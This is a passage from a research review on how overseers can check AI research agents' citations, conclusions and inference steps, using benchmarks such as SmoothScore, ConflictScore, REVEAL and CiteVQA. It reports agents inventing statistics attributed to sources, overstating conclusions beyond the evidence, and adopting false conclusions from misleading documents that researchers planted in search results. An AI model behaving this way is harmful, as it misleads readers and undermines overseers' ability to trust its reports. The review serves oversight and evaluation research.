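*m* = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

If *a* is 0.85, a model with perfect citations would score 85%. Measured scores of 39% and 77% would correspond to true rates of about 34% and 89%. The order of the models would stay the same, but the best ones would look worse than they are. A lenient judge like the one in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* would instead raise every score. The study is stronger evidence that support rates are far below relevance rates, and that models differ, than it is for any exact rate.

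### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

Short answers to everyday searches seem to be better supported by their sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews and used a language model to split them into claims. Of the 98,020 claims they could check, 11.0% were not supported by the cited pages.

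Most of those claims were absent from the sources. Of all the claims, 7.0% appeared on no cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. The quality of the sources was largely unrelated to the accuracy of the claims.

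The 89% support rate for overviews isn't directly comparable with the 39% to 77% for research reports, because the two studies measured support differently. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the full text of all the overview's sources together, so one supporting page was enough. Onweller and colleagues compared each sentence with one source at a time, which penalises sentences that draw on several pages. The questions also differed. More than a third of the overviews were about sport, where a single page often contains the whole answer.

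The figure of one in nine is also probably too high, because the software could not read social media posts and videos. If those had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages and school closure notices had changed by the time the software fetched them, which made some accurate claims look false. The AI judge seems reliable here, since human annotators confirmed 98 of its 100 verdicts in a validation sample.

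### Pointing to the right place

A citation can name the right document and still leave the overseer with 40 pages to search. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can point to the exact evidence for their answers. They used an automated process to write 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, then asked 20 models to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer. To identify the essential evidence, they hid one item at a time and noted when a strong model could no longer answer the question.

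Their main measure, strict attributed accuracy, gives credit only when the answer and the evidence are both good. GPT-5.4 earned an average grade of 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but only 59.0% of its responses met the strict standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest strict score, 76.0%, with an answer grade of 86.1. Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well, with a grade of 85.9, but its strict score was 17.5%. Imprecisely drawn boxes accounted for no more than 5% of the failures. The models much more often marked the wrong page or the wrong item.

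Part of the trouble was the format. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) gave six open models 719 of the same questions but let them quote their evidence in words. Separate software then located each quotation on the page. The share of the essential evidence that the models found rose from at most 8% to between 26% and 47%, but 39% to 65% of their correct answers still lacked adequate evidence. An overseer who checks only whether an answer is right would miss this and would have no quick way to confirm the model's next answer.

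### Finding the agent that made the error

Several agents may handle a fact before it reaches a finished report, and any of them can change it or lose its citation. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published a method in August 2026 for finding where an error began. It starts with a faulty sentence in the final report and compares it with the material that the agent responsible had received:

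1. If nothing in that material fully supports the sentence, the agent invented at least part of it.
2. If only uncited passages support it, the agent relied on material without a source.
3. If cited passages support it but the sentence lacks the citations it needs, the agent dropped them.
4. If the sentence passes all these tests, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the passages and starts again.

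The researchers traced the errors that three open-source systems made on 20 questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were invented content, and the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a smaller model at every stage, 95% of the errors were invented content, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

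Low recall can therefore reflect different problems. A sentence with a missing citation may be true, and the agent may even have read the page that supports it. An overseer can't confirm the sentence without that page, but the remedy is to restore the link, whereas an invented statistic has to be removed.

The results are also some evidence that models struggle when they combine sources. AI-Q's tool for extracting passages from single documents made errors in 3.8% of cases, while its researcher agents, which merge several documents into notes, made errors in 70.8% of their sentences. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the extracted passages instead of the notes, citation recall on 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. An instruction to avoid uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The standard errors for recall are 3 to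 4 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the gain.

The tracing method also depends on an AI judge. On 50 sentences, the judge's verdict matched the human annotators' agreed label 76% of the time.

### How much of the work software can do

Software can now do almost all of the work of checking that cited sources exist. It can test every link, title and identifier in a report, so a person only has to check the cases it can't resolve, such as blocked pages and works missing from the catalogues.

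People now need AI judges to keep up with checking whether sources support an AI's statements. Li and colleagues cite a rate of about 15 claims an hour for human annotators. At that rate, one person would need some 6,500 hours to check the claims in the study of AI Overviews. An AI judge can read them all, and it works best on short factual claims when it has the full source. Saving each page as the agent reads it helps keep that source available. Hirsch and colleagues took their source texts from the systems' logs, so paywalls and later edits could not affect the comparison.

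The judge still needs to be checked against people for each new kind of material. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 to label claims, and concluded that such labels could corroborate human ones only for short factual questions, the easiest of its four datasets. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* recommends using automated checkers to sort claims and having people apply a written rubric where the stakes are high. The sample that people check should include claims the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because a lenient judge's mistakes are mostly among the passes.

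## Comparing the conclusion with all the cited evidence

Both citations in the drug report are accurate, but its conclusion is too strong. The trial in over-60s is evidence against the conclusion, but it appears in the paper that the agent cited for the dose, so someone who checks each statement only against its own source will miss it.

To judge the conclusion, an overseer has to compare it with the full contents of all the cited documents. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often conclusions fail this comparison. They call this fault smoothing, which means stating a conclusion more decisively or broadly than the cited documents as a whole warrant. Unlike an invented claim, a smoothed claim has some support.

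### How SmoothScore works

The researchers' measure, SmoothScore, has five steps. GPT-5-mini carries out the first four and GPT-5 gives the score.

1. A model copies out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight of them, along with their hedges and stated limits. From the drug report it would take the recommendation to prefer drug B for all adults, and leave the trial figures and the dose.
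2. Two agents search the full text of every document the report cites. A support agent collects findings that back the conclusion, such as the lower hospital rate on drug B at ages 18 to 60. A sceptic agent collects findings that contradict or limit it, such as the equal rates in over-60s.
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that each document bears on, then merges the lists. For the drug recommendation, the aspects might be the benefit in younger adults and the benefit in older ones.
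4. A model files each finding under the aspect it concerns, whichever way the finding points.
5. The judge reads the question, the conclusion and the sorted evidence, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
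| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or confidence, but keep the main direction |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the conclusion substantially, or present it as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The drug recommendation would probably score 3, because the preference for drug B still holds but "all adults" has to become "adults up to 60". A stricter judge might decide that excluding an age group narrows the advice enough for a 4. If the agent had recommended drug B for adults up to 60 and left the choice open for older patients, the score would be 1.

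The judge may not use outside knowledge or decide by counting the findings on each side. One report predicted that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents collected 61 findings for this claim and 77 against it, but the judge gave it a 2. The prediction did not require the method to be the only one or to work everywhere, so the opposing findings warranted a caveat rather than a different forecast.

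### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues used 125 questions from four existing tests that require answers combining many documents. They tested four general models with web search, Google's Gemini Deep Research, and two open research agents called DR Tulu and QUEST. The systems wrote 868 reports, which yielded 5,674 conclusions.

The table gives results for ResearcherBench, the largest of the four question sets, and the range across all four.

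| System | Scored 3 or more, ResearcherBench | Scored 4 or 5, ResearcherBench | Scored 3 or more, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 2.3% | 25–27% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 3.2% | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 45–54% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% | 55–73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% | 59–68% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.3% | 35.3% | 85–93% |

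On every set, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more. Scores of 5 were rare, so most of the faulty conclusions contained something worth keeping.

Gemini's reports were the longest and cited the most documents, about 39 each on ResearcherBench compared with 9 for Luna's. That could inflate its scores, since the sceptic agent has more text to search for a limitation. But among reports by the same system, those with more citations scored about the same on average as those with fewer, so the number of documents alone probably doesn't explain the gap between systems.

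The reliability of the percentages depends on the judge. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims with the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written each claim. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96%. The judge agreed with one of these researchers about as often, giving the same score on 56% and coming within one point on 93%.

The agreement is weaker at the threshold that matters. Of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more, the annotator gave 3 or more to only 62%. If that rate held for every system, a person would confirm about 17% of Sol's conclusions as materially smoothed instead of 27%, and about 58% of Gemini's instead of 93%. (These estimates leave out any claims that the judge passed and a person would have flagged.)

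The judge also exaggerated the differences between systems. In the sample, the annotator gave Luna's claims an average score of 1.96 and Gemini's 2.71, while the judge gave them 1.71 and 3.04. Two other AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored more harshly but put Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini in the same order. The wide gap between Luna and Gemini is therefore better established than any single percentage, but the sample is not enough to determine the order of the systems between them.

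A separate experiment tested whether the support and sceptic agents collect useful evidence. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their ResearcherBench reports without searching again, and GPT-5 graded the results against criteria written by experts. Grades rose by 0.4 points for Luna and 1.1 for Sonnet 5 when the models received no new material, by 4.1 and 9.7 when they received the full cited documents, and by 4.4 and 12.0 when they received only the evidence that SmoothScore had collected. That evidence was a tenth to a fifth as long as the documents, so an overseer could read it instead of the sources when time is short.

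### Three ways of overstating a conclusion

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recur across the systems.

In unsupported composition, an agent joins separate findings into a conclusion that none of them establishes. In one report, an agent named three techniques for making large models run faster and concluded that using them together "ensures" that a model can grow without slowing down. The sources showed that each technique can save time in some settings, but nobody had tested the combination, and each has its own drawbacks. The judge gave the claim a 3.

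In scope expansion, an agent drops the conditions under which a result holds, such as when it goes from "18 to 60" to "all adults". For example, a report claimed that a family of image-recognition models needs far fewer parameters than its rivals and is less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones). The cited evidence showed that the models took less compute to train in particular comparisons. Many of these models are as large as their rivals or larger, and they can overfit more when training data is scarce. This claim scored 4.

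Premature closure means writing about an open question as if it were settled. One report said a method for training a shared model across hospitals "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the sources, the method reduces both problems, but performance still falls as the data differ more, and attacks on privacy remain possible. The judge gave this claim a 5.

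The wording of the question also affected smoothing. It was more pronounced when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising, because the agent tended to choose one and drop the qualifications. It was also more pronounced in topic overviews, where an agent might generalise from a single finding to the whole field.

Scope expansion also occurs when a model summarises a single document. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping the quantity from a result so that it seems to apply to a whole group, moving a past result into the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

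Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had conclusions already broad in one of these ways. When simply asked to summarise the same abstracts, Llama 3.3 produced 89 broad summaries. Across different prompts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 raised the share of broad conclusions by 26 to 73 percentage points. Claude models changed it least, by between −1 and 20 points. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries.

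Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies often increased their excess of broad conclusions. The excess rose from 45 to 60 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o and from 26 to 67 for DeepSeek, but fell from 11 to 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These models date from March 2025 or earlier. The measure is also strict, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted every broadening as a departure from the text, including changes of tense that the original researchers might accept. *Generics in science communication*, a 2026 comparison of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unqualified statements, raises the more serious possibility that chatbots summarise findings more broadly than the experts who produced those findings would find appropriate.

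### Full documents and specific instructions

An agent can't report a limitation it hasn't read. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters (roughly 90 words). Sonnet 5 may have read more of its sources, because the 2% includes only pages it fetched in full. Anthropic's search tool also returns page content, but in an encrypted form that the researchers could not inspect.

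Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models answer 61 of the questions again. In some runs, they gave the models the full text of the documents their original reports had cited and turned off web search. In some runs, they instructed the models to state the setting of each result, mention disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language without clear grounds for it. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

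| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Combining the two measures cut the share by more than half for both models, which neither measure did alone. Instructions to be careful seem to help most when the model has the material it needs to follow them.

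The new conclusions were not simply vaguer. In a report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without losing old skills, Luna first wrote that the parts of a model that store old skills should never be frozen permanently. This claim scored 4 because the cited documents contained evidence that freezing works. When given the documents and the instructions, Luna still advised protecting those parts but listed freezing as one way to do it, and the claim scored 1.

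Still, the instructions list almost the same faults the judge checks for, and the researchers scored these reports only with SmoothScore. A model might earn a better score by adding qualifications that readers don't need. The experiment does not show how experts would rate the revised reports.

Opening more pages is not enough either. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, but 55% of its conclusions still scored 3 or more. A second model reads each page and gives QUEST only the extracts relevant to what it was looking for, so QUEST may never receive a limitation stated elsewhere on the page.

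### One-sided answers and conflicting sources

An answer sometimes leaves out one side of a debate altogether. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 questions from a debate website to AI search engines and research agents. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers from research agents ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot.

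GPT-5's result shows that checking whether sources support an answer's statements reveals little about whether the answer is balanced. Over the whole test, which included 135 questions from experts as well as the debate questions, GPT-5's sources supported 87.5% of its relevant statements, but more than half of its answers to the debate questions were one-sided.

The questions did push the systems in one direction. One question was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. On some debates, GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to both versions of the question. The systems have changed since then, and the test is crude. An answer passes if it includes a single sentence for the other side, and fails if it gives only one side, even when the evidence points that way.

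Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, look for disagreement in the documents instead. An AI judge compares each atomic claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers calculate two scores from the labels, and lower is better for both:

ConflictScore-Count = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document ÷ all claims

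ConflictScore-Ratio = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

In one of the paper's examples, four of an answer's six claims have documents both for and against them, so the count score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38. FActScore would give the same answer a perfect 1.0, because at least one document supports each claim.

The drug report yields five claims, and only the recommendation is in dispute. The trial paper partly supports it, which counts as support, but the dosage study arguably contradicts it. The count score is therefore 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, and the ratio score is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1. Both papers would partly support a recommendation that covered both age groups correctly, so it would score 0.

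Equal hospital rates in older patients limit the recommendation but don't flatly contradict it, so a judge might label the dosage study irrelevant. Both scores would then be 0, and the fault would go undetected. SmoothScore suits such cases better because its sceptic agent also looks for limits and conditions.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether prompts help. They gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contested subjects and asked for short reports. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini had a count score of 0.51. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute statements and point out conflicts lowered it to 0.50. The same instructions raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 0.54 to 0.56.

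This seems to contradict the SmoothScore experiment, where careful instructions led to an improvement, but the way conflicts are counted may explain part of the difference. If a report says that one source found a benefit and another found none, the software can split the sentence into two claims. Each claim gives only one source's finding and is counted as a conflict, even though the report is balanced.

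Telling a model about specific conflicts worked better. On a test of common misconceptions, Liu and colleagues had four models answer, showed them where their documents conflicted, and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points, but the second attempts also introduced a few errors. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

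### How one misleading document changes a report

ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, so it doesn't show an overseer which side of a conflict to believe. Research agents also have trouble judging which side to believe. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a model generate documents that supported it. They then added these documents to the agents' search results and counted the reports in which the agents endorsed the false conclusion.

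Without the documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% of reports did across six combinations of open-source agents and models. Gemini Deep Research adopted it in 27% of reports after receiving one document and 54% after receiving three.

Timing mattered more than the document's rank in the search results. The open-source agents adopted the false material in 40.5% of reports when they encountered it at the start of their research, and in 85.5% when they encountered it just before writing. Presentation mattered too. Adoption averaged 61.0% for documents that looked like scientific papers and 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts.

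The models could recognise the falsehoods. Before the experiment, five models with search tools checked each document, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five classed as misleading. Three of those models also ran the open-source agents. A model could therefore reject a document when asked to check it, then accept the same document's conclusion during a longer task.

If someone published such a document, a report that cited it could pass both citation checks, because the page would exist and would contain the claim. Comparing the conclusion with all the cited evidence would help only if the agent had also cited a source that contradicted the claim. The experiment does not show how often agents come across documents like these, since the researchers wrote them to fit the questions and made sure the agents could find them.

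### AI judges and mixed evidence

The AI judges that compare conclusions with evidence have a similar weakness. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four recent models claims from a fact-checking dataset and evidence that human annotators had collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, they answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases.

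They did this even though they were told not to turn a conflicting case into a refutation and were given three worked examples in which the right answer was "conflicting". With neutral instructions, they picked a side 59% to 64% of the time.

Xu then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether the same evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. They quoted a passage for each side every time. When the evidence pointed one way and they had judged it correctly, they answered yes in only about 8% and 12% of cases, respectively. The other two models failed a test of whether this question worked on them, so their answers are weak evidence.

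Having a judge write down the evidence first only partly solves the problem. When the models had to list the findings for and against a claim before giving a verdict, three of the four picked a side less often. But in 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side, its list contained evidence for the other side. SmoothScore's judge also writes down the objections before it gives a score, so it could make the same mistake.

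Confidence scores and voting did not solve the problem either. In an earlier panel of three models, average confidence was 0.90 when the panel wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it was right to pick one. In 13 of 27 wrong verdicts, one model declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. An overseer who uses several judges should therefore look at the dissenting verdicts as well as the majority's.

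The size of the problem depends on the dataset's labels, and Xu started but did not finish a human review of them. One claim labelled as conflicting is that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with a confidence of 0.96, and some human fact-checkers might defend that verdict.

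Models have done better at appraising one paper at a time with a detailed questionnaire. An August 2026 study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, covers 24 papers on whether a virus like one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Seven specialists, three per paper, and four models answered questions about the strength of each paper's evidence. The researchers then checked whether adding each model's answers to the specialists' answers reduced agreement.

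The level of agreement for GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano was statistically indistinguishable from that among the specialists alone. Two Gemini 2.5 models did almost as well, but they too often classified papers as meeting the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

This is good evidence that models can do much of the groundwork for weighing a conclusion. However, the specialists often disagreed, which makes matching them easier than matching a known right answer. At least two of the three specialists gave the same answer on 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but a standard measure of agreement among all three was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect. The models were weakest at judging a study's methods and spotting contradictions within a paper, and both skills matter when sources conflict. The study did not test whether the models could combine the 24 papers into one conclusion.

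### Evidence the agent never cited

None of the checks on cited documents can detect relevant evidence that the agent left out. SmoothScore's judge, for example, is instructed to treat the evidence it receives as "the entire universe". Suppose the agent did not cite a third trial, which found more hospital stays on drug B among patients with kidney disease. A recommendation of drug B for everyone up to 60 could then score a perfect 1 and still be bad advice for some of them.

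The easiest way to extend the check is to include documents that the agent found but did not cite. Some services list these alongside the answer. In the DeepTRACE audit, YouChat's research agent did not cite 66% of the sources it listed. For other systems, the overseer would need the session log to find these documents. ConflictScore can use any set of documents, so a checker could run it on everything the agent retrieved.

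To find a trial that the agent missed, the checker needs to run a new search. It should look for evidence against the conclusion, using different search terms and, if possible, different databases. For a medical question, it could also consult systematic reviews, which aim to collect all the studies on a question, and trial registers, which list trials whose results may not have appeared in any journal.

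The new search has to be independent of the old one. Rasheed and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer often works from the same evidence as the AI that wrote the report, so it checks whether the report is consistent and misses errors made earlier. In the experiment with misleading documents, Zhu and colleagues had a second agent search for evidence on each claim in the finished report and correct the report. The share of reports with the false conclusion fell from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The second agent ran on the same model as the first and searched a collection that still contained the misleading documents, so it could also find and rely on them.

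Searching again does little for a judge that already has the evidence for both sides but picks one. In that case, the overseer needs to ask directly whether the sources disagree and check that the conclusion includes the answer. No search can prove that nothing is missing, but a checker can record the databases and search terms it used so that a specialist can see where it might have missed a relevant trial.

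## Checking each inference step

An overseer who compares a report's conclusion with its sources may learn that the conclusion is too strong but not where the argument went wrong. To find the faulty step, the overseer has to go through the argument in order and judge whether each inference follows from the steps before it.

Most research on checking inference steps uses short arguments, in which a language model answers a question in a few written steps. The checkers judge the written argument, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

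### Separate labels for evidence and inference

Jacovi and colleagues had people check evidence and inference as separate tasks and published the results as a dataset called REVEAL. Annotators first marked whether a step was relevant and whether it was an evidence step, an inference step or both. They then compared each evidence step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and marked it as fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported. They marked an inference step as correct if it followed from the question and the earlier steps, assuming every stated fact was true.

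In the Texas and California example, the comparison counts as a correct inference even though the figure for Texas is wrong. An answer from the project's pilot rounds has correct facts but a faulty inference. It states that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, then concludes that a black widow would have a use for peaches.

Each task assumes the result of the other, so different people can do them, and after the pilot rounds the researchers assigned some annotators to only one. The inference labels still depend on one another, because REVEAL treats a step's correctness as undefined if the step builds on a faulty inference.

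*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule for medical answers. Its annotators do not mark a step as a factual error merely because it follows logically from an earlier false premise.

REVEAL's error rates are now mostly of historical interest because the answers came from GPT-3 and two Google models of the same period. Its main set has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps in total. In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step lacked full support, and 18.5% contained a faulty inference. Only 200 answers had neither fault.

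The gap between 77.3% and 18.5% partly reflects how the researchers looked for evidence. Of the 40 unsupported steps they rechecked, 21 were true, and the search had often failed to find a paragraph that showed whether a step was true. The answers also contained more evidence steps than inference steps, which gave them more chances to fail on evidence.

People found neither task easy. Agreement between annotators was 0.49 for evidence and 0.46 for inference, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers moved the answers with the most disagreement, 18% of the total, to a separate set, so the main set tests checkers on the clearer cases.

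### How the first checkers did

The table shows macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for five automatic checkers on REVEAL. The two-label task is to decide whether a paragraph supports a step, and the three-label task also requires telling a contradiction from a lack of evidence. The last row is calculated from the share of each label in the data.

| Checker | Support, two labels | Support, three labels | Inference |
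|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| T5 (natural language inference model) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| Always choosing the commonest label | 43 | 27 | 44 |

The four general language models tended to label inferences as correct. GPT-3's F1 was 86.7 on correct inferences but 32.2 on faulty ones, and even PaLM 2's was 90.3 on correct inferences and 64.9 on faulty ones. An overseer who relied on these models would have accepted many of the errors the models were supposed to catch.

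Jacovi and colleagues concluded that checkers struggle more with inference than with support. With two labels for each task, all five checkers did worse on inference. With three labels for support, four of the five did better on inference, and the best support score, 70.7, was below the best inference score, 77.6. But a third label makes the task harder, especially as only 6% of the pairs were contradictions, so the two-label comparison is fairer and backs their conclusion. The three-label scores also show that these checkers often couldn't tell whether a source contradicted a claim or merely didn't mention it, which an overseer needs to know to repair the claim.

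The T5 model, which was trained to predict entailment, was the best at checking support and the worst at checking inference. A high score on one task is therefore weak evidence of skill at the other. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that nine common datasets mainly require a checker to find a passage that directly settles the claim. Few of their claims require combining several sentences or reasoning about numbers. This may explain why a checker can do well on such datasets without being able to follow an argument, though the analysis relies on reasoning written by a single model, GPT-4o mini.

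The researchers also compared two ways of judging a whole answer. In one, the model read the answer and its evidence and gave a single verdict. In the other, it judged each step, and the answer failed if any step did. Judging each step raised PaLM 2's score from 61.9 to 76.4 and GPT-3's from 35.6 to 71.9, which is higher than PaLM 2's score with a single verdict. Most of the gain came from recognising bad answers, which made up 80% of the set.

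### The arithmetic of a long argument

A few unreliable inferences can do more damage than many fairly reliable evidence steps. Suppose a report has ten evidence steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and three inference steps, each with a 90% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.98¹⁰ × 0.90³ ≈ 0.82 × 0.73 ≈ 0.60

Checking the evidence perfectly would raise this only to about 0.73, because the three inferences would still be as unreliable as before. Checking the inferences perfectly would raise it to about 0.82, and there would be fewer than a third as many steps to check.

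Errors in a real argument are rarely independent, since a misread figure can lead to a bad comparison and then to a bad recommendation. If no report contained more than one error, the error rates would add up, and 10 × 2% + 3 × 10% = 50% of reports would contain one. If errors overlapped as much as possible, only 10% of reports would. The share of reports without an error could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 90%, or from 70% to 90% if the evidence were perfect.

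Multiplying the rates gives the exact chance that every step is right, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each rate is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier steps are right. A developer using the formula should therefore measure error rates only on steps where all the earlier steps are right.

An early error may also be hard to see until later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how an error in a maths solution can pass through several plausible steps before an obvious failure appears. An overseer who finds a bad step should therefore check the earlier steps behind it before correcting it.

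A faulty step does not always produce a wrong answer either. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied answers that ten models wrote from supplied texts. Of the answers with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still reached the right conclusion. The 60% in the calculation is therefore the chance that the whole argument is sound, and the chance that its conclusion is true may be higher.

### Newer models as checkers

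Pham and colleagues also tested how well recent models find faulty steps. One half of their test uses questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and nearly all the errors in that half are misuses of evidence. The other half uses passages from law school, business school and civil service entrance exams, and nearly all its errors are bad inferences. People labelled 2,044 steps in 437 answers. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the two question sets in each half.

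| Checker | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 37.3 |

The best models no longer seem to be worse at checking inference than at checking evidence, while small models still are. The two halves of the test use different texts and have different shares of faulty steps, so small differences between the columns mean little. The test is also harder than everyday checking, because the researchers chose answers on which AI judges had disagreed.

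Among the faulty inferences, 34.4% were overreaching claims, where the conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. The drug report makes this mistake when it goes from "18 to 60" to "all adults". Checkers did better when the researchers gave them a list of such error types. Without the list, Gemma's average score over both halves fell from 77.5 to 68.8.

Some strong models still miss many errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 solutions to advanced maths competition problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. Their main measure, balanced F1, combines the share of faulty steps a checker catches with the share of sound steps it passes. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. About 82% of the steps Opus flagged were faulty, but it caught only 62.5% of the faulty steps.

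A checker with that catch rate could still help a great deal. If it caught 62.5% of the faulty inferences in the earlier calculation, and someone corrected each one, the reliability of an inference would rise from 90% to about 96%. With perfect evidence, the chance of a sound argument would rise from 73% to 89%. But the catch rate comes from mathematics and may be lower for arguments about medicine or policy.

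Wang and colleagues caught more errors by using several judges. In their system, each judge independently lists the faults it finds, and the judges then debate the lists or another model merges them. In a debate, unlike in a majority vote, a fault that only one judge found can still count if no other judge contests it. Three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus.

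### Checking while the agent works

A checker can also correct an argument while the model is still writing it. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, built a checker that does this for questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. (It shares only its name with SAFE, the 2024 fact-checker that splits answers into claims.)

The model writes one step at a time, and each step has to state a single relation between two things, such as who directed a film. A separate, specially trained model compares the step with the passages and the earlier steps. If it finds an error, it says what is wrong and how to fix it, and the first model tries again, up to three times. It looks for four kinds of error:

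- **Procedural:** the step repeats an earlier one or does not connect to the argument.
- **Attribution:** the step includes something that is not in the passages.
- **Logical:** the step gives the wrong relation between things that the passages do mention.
- **Final answer:** the steps hold up, but the model does not reach the right answer.

The checker raised the average accuracy of five small and medium-sized models from 76.7% to 85.6% on 3,000 questions. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell to 75.2%. Advice on how to fix a step helped more than an explanation of the error. Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% with explanations alone and 85.4% with advice alone.

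Stronger models gained less. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Each result comes from only 300 questions, so chance could explain much of each gain.

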